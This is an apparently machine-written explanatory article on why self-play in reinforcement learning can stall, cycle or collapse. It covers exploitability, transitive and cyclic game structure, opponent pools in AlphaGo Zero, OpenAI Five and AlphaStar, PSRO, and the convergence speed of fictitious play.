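# Self-play without human feedback: why repeated play against oneself can stop improving

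## What self-play is and how it can stop improving

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which the learner's opponent, partner or problem-setter is a current or past copy of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. The survey also notes that self-play can settle on inferior strategies and takes a great deal of computing.

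The main attraction of self-play is that it provides a steady supply of suitable opponents. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained backgammon players against fixed opponents of three strengths. Against the weakest, learning was fast at first but slowed as wins became easy. Against the strongest, it was very slow until the learner began to win some games. Players trained against themselves did better than all of these, because the opponent improved along with the learner and kept the chance of winning near 50 per cent. When one side is far stronger, a small change in its play hardly alters the result, so the result barely shows whether the change was an improvement.

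### The loop, step by step

The player plays a game against a copy of itself. The program records the moves and the result. Training then shifts the player's policy, the rule it uses to choose moves, towards the moves that won. The new version replaces the copy, and the process repeats.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017, follows this loop on a large scale. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. It stores the move probabilities that this search produces,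 along with the game's eventual winner. Training adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities come closer to the search's and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 per cent.

The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Each round of training moves some of that extra strength into the network, so the next search starts from better guesses. Simpler forms of self-play have no search to learn from and only make the winning side's moves more likely.

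### Equilibrium and how to measure the distance from it

A policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The strategy space is the set of all policies a player could follow. It grows very quickly with the size of the game. A player who never randomises and has m moves in each of n positions has mⁿ policies. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, puts the number of positions in backgammon above 10²⁰, with about 20 legal moves for each roll of the dice. No computer could list or compare all the policies for a game of that size.

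A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, so it is a natural target for training. In other games, an equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to do well. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If both hunt rabbits, they are at an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, but both would earn more by hunting the stag.

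Two quantities measure how far players are from equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Exploitability is how much a best response wins against a policy, beyond what it would win against equilibrium play. The duality gap is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response. If u(x, y) is the first player's average score when the players use policies x and y, then

duality gap = (highest u(x′, y) over all x′) − (lowest u(x, y′) over all y′).

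The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Player's average score per game |
|---|---|
| Rock | ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0 |
| Paper | ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25 |
| Scissors | ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = 0.25 |

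The best response to the rock-heavy policy is to always play paper, which wins an average of 0.25 a game. Mixing in rock or scissors would lower the opponent's winnings. At equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time and neither can win on average, so the rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25. If both players follow the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the duality gap, which is the sum of these gains, is 0.5.

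In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute a best response exactly. Researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular policy, but how well that opponent does gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

### Why a score against oneself cannot show progress

A player scores 50 per cent on average against an exact copy of itself, whether it is a beginner or a champion, provided the two take turns at any advantage such as moving first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who choose rock too often break even, and so do two perfect players.

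Comparing the player with its previous version can also mislead, because a new version can beat the old one and still be much easier for other opponents to beat. Suppose the rock-heavy player learns from its losses and switches to constant paper. It now beats its predecessor by 0.25 a game, but it loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 1.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that the basic self-play loop assumes a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in a transitive game, where A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, but fails in a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors.

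Chance can also stop self-play from improving. Pollack and Blair used a very simple form of self-play in which a champion network played a slightly altered challenger, and the champion's weights moved a little towards the challenger's if the challenger won three games out of four. They also tested the champions against an outside program called PUBEVAL. The win rate against PUBEVAL climbed from zero to about 33 per cent over 20,000 rounds and then began to falter. Meanwhile, challengers were beating champions more and more often, which would have looked like progress without the outside test. Pollack and Blair thought the network had probably drifted because so few games could not separate a better player from a lucky one. When they required more wins from each challenger, the win rate rose to about 40 per cent. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test guards against luck in the same way, though it still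 compares a new network with only one opponent.

Improvement can stop in different ways, and the right remedy depends on which one occurs. On a plateau, training continues but the player stops improving. In a cycle, the player returns to earlier strategies, for instance from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In a collapse, it loses ability or variety it had gained. In every case the player scores 50 per cent against a copy of itself. It scores the same at equilibrium, where a plateau is the desired result, so telling success from failure requires measuring exploitability or testing the player against a set of outside opponents.

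### Checkers, backgammon and Go

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a form of self-play working in the 1950s. His checkers program judged a position by adding up 16 weighted features, drawn from a list of 38 that he had written. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel describes two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept its own fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. After 28 games the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", although its learning was erratic and bad play by the opponent often led it to make the wrong adjustments.

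The program was weaker than its reputation. After it won a publicised game in 1962, many people concluded that computers had mastered checkers. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it lost all eight of its games in 1966 against the two contenders for the world title. In 1967, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the method of adjusting weights "soon approached a plateau". He blamed the list of features. The list's quality depended on the people who had drawn it up, and playing more games could not add features it lacked.

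TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, came closer to learning its own features. One neural network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random play. After each move, training shifted its estimate of the outcome towards the estimate it made one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that challenged top players also used some human knowledge, in the form of Neurogammon's hand-designed features. One of them lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. After the program's analysis showed a better opening move, experts gave up one they had favoured for 30 years.

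It is unclear how much of this success came from the learning method. Pollack and Blair's crude procedure also produced a competent player, though well below TD-Gammon's best, and they attributed much of the success to backgammon itself. The dice make the games vary, and a losing player can often recover.

Go has no dice, which makes AlphaGo Zero's results more striking. Silver and colleagues report that it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, a program with the same basic design that had started from human games, by 89 to 11. Training showed none of the oscillation or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts.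 It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis attribute the program's strength to its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge".

AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied one design to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as stronger than the rival programs in all three games. Anyone who makes the general claim that self-play must stall without human examples has to account for these results.

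### What people still supply

"Without human feedback" means that training uses no human demonstrations, ratings or opponents. People still contribute knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues list what they built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the complete rules: the legal moves, the position each move leads to, and when a game ends. It also had an exact scoring method, which they chose because the usual human ones are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. The network's structure matched the 19-by-19 board, and the program could treat rotated and reflected positions as equivalent. AlphaZero did not use this equivalence, but it too needed rules and a definition of winning.

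The definition of winning matters most. Samuel had to tell his program that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He observed that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. Self-play could not correct the error because Alpha and Beta would both share it.

Samuel chose checkers partly because its goal and rules are definite, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack definite rules. Much of what people want from language models, the systems behind chatbots, also lacks them. Two copies of a model can argue, negotiate or set each other questions. A program can check a sum or count the money at the end of a negotiation, but no rule determines which of two explanations is clearer or which piece of advice is wiser.

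Some recent systems have a single model write tasks and then attempt them, and some of these take the reward from the model's own answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, write that self-play of this general type has brought strong gains in reasoning, but that collapse is "widely observed and poorly understood". *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists majority voting among the methods in use, in which the model answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer. If most of the answers contain the same mistake, training rewards that mistake. In Go, the final position determines who won regardless of what the players believed, but for most uses of language it is still unclear what could provide such an independent check.

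## Cycles, and training against a pool of opponents

Even when the rules determine the winner, as in Go, a player can beat its predecessor in every round of training and still end up where it started. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the first player always chooses rock and each round produces a best response to the latest version, the player switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

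| Version | Always plays | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws |

Version 4 is identical to version 1, and every version has an exploitability of 1. The problem is the choice of opponent. Each step already finds the correct best response to the opponent it is given, so a bigger network or a more accurate best response would not help.

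### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Most games are partly contests of strength and partly cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, and Balduzzi and colleagues worked out how to separate the two parts. They write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. Swapping the players reverses the sign, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w).

In a transitive game, every player has a rating f, and the difference in ratings gives the result:

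φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In games where a higher-rated player does better against every opponent, it does not matter which opponent a learner trains against. Self-play works in these games because each win over the latest version means a higher rating.

In a cyclic game, each player's score averages zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides alike is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

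To find the two parts in a small example, suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3 points, and A and C draw. If each player also draws with itself, the average scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These averages are the ratings. The cyclic part is what remains of each result after subtracting the difference between the two players' ratings.

| Match | Actual score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
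|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 2. A ranking by average score would put A first and C last, but would not show that C can draw with A. The split depends on who is in the group, since a fourth player would change the averages.

Balduzzi and colleagues use a purely cyclic game, the disc game, as a test case. Each player is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and the score is

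φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. A player therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those on the other side. The best response to any point except the centre lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from that point. Starting from (1, 0), the best responses are (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. The equilibrium is the centre, which draws with everyone, but this sequence never reaches it.

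### The spinning top

According to Balduzzi and colleagues, cycles often arise when players move at the same time or cannot see everything, as in StarCraft and poker. Go has neither feature, yet *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. AlphaGo Zero still trained without oscillating, and the paper proposes an explanation of why such cycles need not stop a learner.

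The proof gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies its own number, which the strategy encodes in the order it places its stones. A Go board has 361 points, which divide into two halves of 180 with one left over. Each player places stones only in its own half, so every move is legal and nobody captures anything. A player can fill its 180 points in 180! different orders, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so every strategy can have a different order. Once both numbers are on the board, each strategy looks up the pair in a fixed table of who should win, and the listed loser resigns.

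Because the table can contain any results, Czarnecki and colleagues choose one in which each strategy beats all the lower-numbered ones, except that the last loses to the first. The same construction works in any game where players can signal to each other while each can still win or lose. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies. A video game that accepts 60 actions a second allows at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ in ten minutes of play.

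These are terrible Go strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that people would be unlikely to use them. They suggest that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling among players of similar skill. The top is narrow because few styles work at the highest level, and the bottom is narrow because it is hard to lose to everyone. In the wide middle, many styles beat one another without any being better overall.

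In a simplified but precise version, a game has k layers if its strategies divide into groups L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ such that every strategy in an earlier layer beats every strategy in a later one, and the layers grow in size up to the largest and then shrink. Any cycle then stays within one layer, and moving to an earlier layer is real progress.

Czarnecki and colleagues use this definition to work out how many opponents a learner needs. In their process, the pool has a fixed size, and at each step a new strategy that beats every member replaces one of them. The process converges if the pool is at least as large as the strongest layer that any member has reached, provided that layer lies above the widest one. If all the members are still below the widest layer, the pool must be as large as that layer.

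This is because a strategy from a weaker layer can never beat the whole pool, so the best layer reached cannot get worse. A new strategy from that same layer must beat every strategy already in the pool. If the pool has room for the whole layer, eventually no strategy left in that layer can do this, and the next one added must come from a stronger layer. Ordinary self-play uses a pool of one, so it has this guarantee only where a layer contains a single strategy, whereas rock-paper-scissors needs a pool of three.

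### Testing the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that proving long cycles exist does not establish the spinning-top shape, so they looked for it in nine games. For the board games, they collected about 1,000 search programs per game, with varying strength and random choices, including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the programs, set aside the programs it used as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and smaller at both ends.

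Another experiment with the same programs varied the pool size. Each pool started with the weakest programs, and at every step the weakest program that could beat the pool on average replaced the oldest member. Small pools cycled in all nine games, but above a critical size almost all pools reached the strongest programs. In the disc game no pool size stopped the cycling, while in an artificial game with purely transitive results a pool of one was enough.

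The evidence is more limited than the phrase "real world games" suggests. The Go boards were three by three and four by four, and most of the other games were similarly small. The StarCraft players all came from one training run, and Czarnecki and colleagues describe them as a heavily skewed sample.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human games from the chess websites Lichess and FICS. Since nobody can write down a person's full strategy, they grouped players by rating and treated each narrow band as one strategy. Cycling peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side. When they simulated pool training on these data, pools of 50 or more converged.

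Some of this pattern may come from the method. Where two rating bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result predicted from the ratings, and such predictions cannot contain a cycle. Most people play at middling ratings, so gaps are probably rarest there and cycles had the best chance of showing up. Each rating band also averages the results of many people with different styles, which can hide cycles between individuals. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycling may be one reason players get stuck at 1300 to 1700. But rating systems usually start everyone at the same number, which could also help explain why so many players are in that range.

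None of this proves much about trained neural networks. The convergence result assumes that training can always find a strategy that beats the whole pool if one exists, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. Real games also do not divide into perfect layers. Even if they did, Czarnecki and colleagues note that finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the entire game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game.

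The account could explain why AlphaGo Zero managed without a pool. Lookahead search rules out many weak moves, so the program may have started high on the spinning top, where there is little cycling. This is plausible, but Czarnecki and colleagues infer how high each famous system started partly from how elaborate its training method was, so AlphaGo Zero's needing only simple self-play cannot also count as evidence for the explanation.

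### Playing against past versions

The simplest remedy is to keep old versions and continue playing against them. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all the previous ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second again plays paper. Against a pool of rock and paper, paper averages 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third version also plays paper. Scissors becomes a best response only when paper makes up a larger share of the pool.

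Over many rounds, the pool approaches an equal split among the three options, which is the equilibrium. The individual versions do not improve, since each still plays a single option and loses to one of the others. A user who wanted unexploitable play would have to pick a version from the pool at random for each game.

OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, used past versions more loosely. In the game, two teams of five compete to destroy a structure in the other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained for ten months without records of human games. The network played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past ones. The developers included past versions to prevent what they call "strategy collapse",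 in which the network forgets how to handle varied opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the chance of choosing it, pᵢ, was proportional to e to the power qᵢ. A new version joined every ten training steps with a score equal to the highest in the pool. If the current network beat version i, that version's score fell:

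qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some versions play rarely. Opponents that the network could reliably beat therefore dropped out of use, while those that still caused trouble kept returning. Early on, rapid progress soon made old versions useless as opponents. As progress slowed, the selection spread over many more of them.

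In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played the public online for four days and won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but without those games its win rate would still be about 99 per cent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Berner and colleagues say that they settled many details of the system without fully testing the alternatives, so the victories do not show how much the past opponents contributed.

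### Choosing the mixture: double oracle and PSRO

Giving every past version equal weight wastes games on opponents that no longer matter. An alternative is to work out which members of the pool matter and train against those. This approach goes back to the double oracle algorithm of McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). Their main example is a robot that plans a route while an adversary decides where to put sensors. There are too many routes and sensor positions to list, so the algorithm starts with a few of each and adds more as needed.

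In each round, the algorithm first finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies collected so far. It then searches the full game for a best response for each side to the other side's equilibrium mixture, and adds these responses to the collection. If neither side can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game and the algorithm stops.

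In rock-paper-scissors, if the algorithm starts with only rock, the best response is paper, so it adds paper. When the only choices are rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No strategy does better against that mix, so the algorithm stops. It had to collect every strategy in the game before stopping, and in the worst case the same happens in larger games.

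*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to games where even a single best response is too hard to compute. In its algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each item in the collection is a whole policy, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against a mixture of the opponent's existing ones. The program then plays the new policy against the others to fill in a table of average scores, uses the table to choose a new mixture, and repeats.

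The rule for choosing the mixture is open, and several older methods turn out to be special cases.

| Opponent that the new policy trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The policy that the other side is still training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| The other side's latest finished policy | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| All finished policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
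| An equilibrium mixture of the finished policies | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues point out that new policies trained only to respond to an equilibrium get no practice in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. Their version therefore gives every policy in the collection at least a small chance of being selected as an opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared several of these rules in two strongly cyclic games. In one, Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Self-play did worst in both games, behind fictitious play and the equilibrium rule. The best results came from a new rule that trained each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against policies it already beat or drew with. This rule was meant to keep the policies varied, since training rock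 to cope with paper would make it more like scissors.

That comparison matched only the final player from self-play against whole collections of players. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every version self-play produced, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and the equilibrium rule in Blotto. It still came last in the other game, but by a smaller margin. Part of a pool's advantage therefore seems to come from having several players to choose from at the end, regardless of which opponents they trained against.

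PSRO requires a lot of computation. With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, and each entry takes many games to estimate. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that playing these games takes up most of the method's computing time. Training the responses also takes a lot of data and, according to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), isn't guaranteed to find a good one. If training misses a winning response, the process can stop early with a weakness uncorrected. The theory also focuses on two-player zero-sum games, and its guarantees fail outside them, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019). Some recent agents use no pool and prevent cycling by changing how the policy updates.

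### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained against the most elaborate pool. In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time and see only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a "league" of 12 learning agents that regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as opponents. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 copies.

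Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar began with human play. A network learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Without further training, this network rated above 84 per cent of human players. Every agent in the league started as a copy of it.

Three of the agents were main agents, one for each of the game's three races, or factions, and were meant to become strong against everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against all the saved copies. The other 15 per cent were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and against past exploiters, whose role was to find weaknesses.

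The program chose saved opponents by how hard they were to beat. Each opponent's weight in the draw was (1 − x) to the power p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive number. A larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. If p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they receive about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of the games. Fictitious play would give each a third. Under this rule, the agent keeps playing regularly against a rare strategy that beats it, even if the pool contains hundreds of opponents it beats easily.

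Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter won more than 70 per cent of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, it added a copy of itself to the league and went back to the original imitation network. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every saved player, and sometimes restarted too. The main agents then had to learn to defend against the strategies the exploiters had found.

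The results suggest that this division of labour worked. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The league trained three exploiters for every main agent, so exploiters would be expected to appear in more cycles, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. In anonymous online matches, the final versions were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Those matches did not test how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find a weakness.

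### What each part of AlphaStar contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the system on one map, with one race and a limited amount of training. They rated them on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603. The first comparison changed only the choice of opponents.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
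|---|---|---|
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play's rating was almost as high as the best mixture's. But on average over training, there was some past version that it beat only 46 per cent of the time, so it was losing to an earlier version of itself. The two methods that used only past versions forgot much less but learned more slowly. Combining them with self-play kept nearly all of self-play's speed and removed most of the forgetting.

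Adding main exploiters to this mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. So training opponents to find weaknesses helped considerably more than replaying old versions did.

Human data made a far larger difference than either. This comparison used the half-and-half mixture without exploiters.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
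| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the "very easy" opponent. The test may explain some of the gap, because the agents that set the ratings had started from human play. Training was also limited, so it is unclear what a much longer run would have achieved. Cycling was probably not the problem, since the agent had the same pool of past opponents as the version that scored 1,540.

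Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse, so training steers it away from aircraft. It would have to make a long sequence of good decisions by chance to discover that aircraft are worth building. A pool of its own past versions doesn't help, because none of them has learned to use aircraft either, although the imitation network could already use them.

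OpenAI Five mastered a complex video game without human replays, but its designers helped it in other ways. They restricted the game to 17 of its 117 characters, wrote fixed rules for buying equipment, and used their knowledge of the game to choose rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources. They also adjusted the difficulty of Roshan, a powerful creature that teams can kill. Early networks always lost to Roshan and would have learned to avoid it permanently, so Berner and colleagues set its health randomly between zero and full in each training game. This let the network win sometimes and learn that Roshan was worth fighting.

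## How slowly play nears equilibrium in very large games

Training against past opponents can stop a player from cycling, but it is only useful if the player gets close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds. Mathematicians have studied the speed of convergence most closely for fictitious play, which gives all past opponents equal weight. Fictitious play always approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many options, but in some of these games it does so extremely slowly.

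### Fictitious play by hand

The theory treats a game as a table of payoffs, with a row for each of the first player's options and a column for each of the second's. An option can be a single move, such as rock, or a complete policy for a long game. In every round:

1. Each player works out what each of its options would have scored in total against all the opponent's past choices.
2. It plays the option with the highest total, which is a best response to the opponent's average play.
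3. Both players add the new choices to the record.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock. If totals tie, they prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors. Both see the same record, so they always make the same choice.

| Round | Both play | Rock's total afterwards | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
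| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | −3 | 1 |

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the general pattern. The players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After m of these runs, they have played 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2m − 1) = m² rounds. The highest total rises only around a switch, and after m runs it is about 2m/3.

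A best response to the average strategy wins the highest total divided by the number of rounds, or about 2/(3m) per game. Each player could gain this much, so after t = m² rounds the duality gap is about 4/(3√t).

| Rounds | Share of rock, paper and scissors | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.44 |
| 900 | 31.1%, 33.3%, 35.6% | 0.044 |
| 90,000 | 33.1%, 33.3%, 33.6% | 0.0044 |

Making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

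### Only the average approaches equilibrium

An opponent can fully exploit a player's latest choice, however long play continues. In round 900, both players choose scissors for the 59th time in a row, and an opponent who expected this would win every game. A developer can train another network to imitate the whole collection of past versions instead of keeping them all and picking one at random.

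Even the average does not always settle on one policy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games with many equilibria. In one example, two players each call heads or tails, and the first wins 1 point if the calls match. The second player can instead concede a quarter of a point whatever the first calls. The first player is then at equilibrium with any mix that calls heads between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Moon proves that in games of this kind, a player who starts with no record never settles on any one of these mixes, however it breaks ties. Its average still approaches the set of equilibrium mixes, so its exploitability falls towards zero.

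### Robinson's proof and Karlin's conjecture

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to calculate equilibria. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that it works for every finite two-player zero-sum game. She divided play into long blocks and tracked the total gap, which is the duality gap multiplied by the number of rounds.

In some blocks, every option of both players is a best response at some point. This limits how far apart the totals can be, so the total gap at the end of such a block is at most four times the largest payoff times the block's length, regardless of what happened earlier.

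In other blocks, at least one option is never a best response, so play there is the same as fictitious play in a smaller game without that option. If the theorem holds for smaller games, the total gap grows only slowly during a sufficiently long block. The gap is always zero in a game where each player has one option, so by induction the argument extends to games of any size. In each of them, the total gap eventually grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the duality gap shrinks to zero.

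The proof also gives a speed limit, though a very weak one. To bring the gap down to ε, each option removed multiplies the number of rounds the proof requires by a factor proportional to 1/ε. Reducing a table with m rows and n columns to a single entry takes m + n − 2 removals. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

When each player has ten options, this bound allows a tenfold reduction in the gap to take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. If each option is a whole policy, the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. A game with only two moves in each of ten positions has 1,024 policies per player, and the bound is t^(−1/2046).

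In rock-paper-scissors, the gap shrinks much faster than the bound of t^(−1/4) guarantees. In 1959, the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, with a constant factor that could vary from game to game but an exponent that would not depend on the number of options. If Karlin had been right, shrinking the gap tenfold would never take much more than a hundred times as many rounds. Researchers later showed that several related learning methods reach this rate, and in experiments fictitious play seemed to reach it too.

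### Games built to be slow

The first counterexample came 55 years later, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014). Each player names a number from 1 to n, and the first player scores 1 if the numbers match. The gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). The totals are whole numbers, so they often tie, and the paper breaks each tie in whatever way keeps play slow. It builds the slow run for three numbers from long stretches of the slow run for two, and builds the runs for larger n in the same way.

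A sensible player would not break ties this way. In Daskalakis and Pan's simulations, random tie-breaking appeared to restore Karlin's rate. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved that the number-matching game converges at Karlin's rate if each player always breaks ties in the same order. They thought the conjecture was probably true for all games if the tie-breaking rule was fixed in advance.

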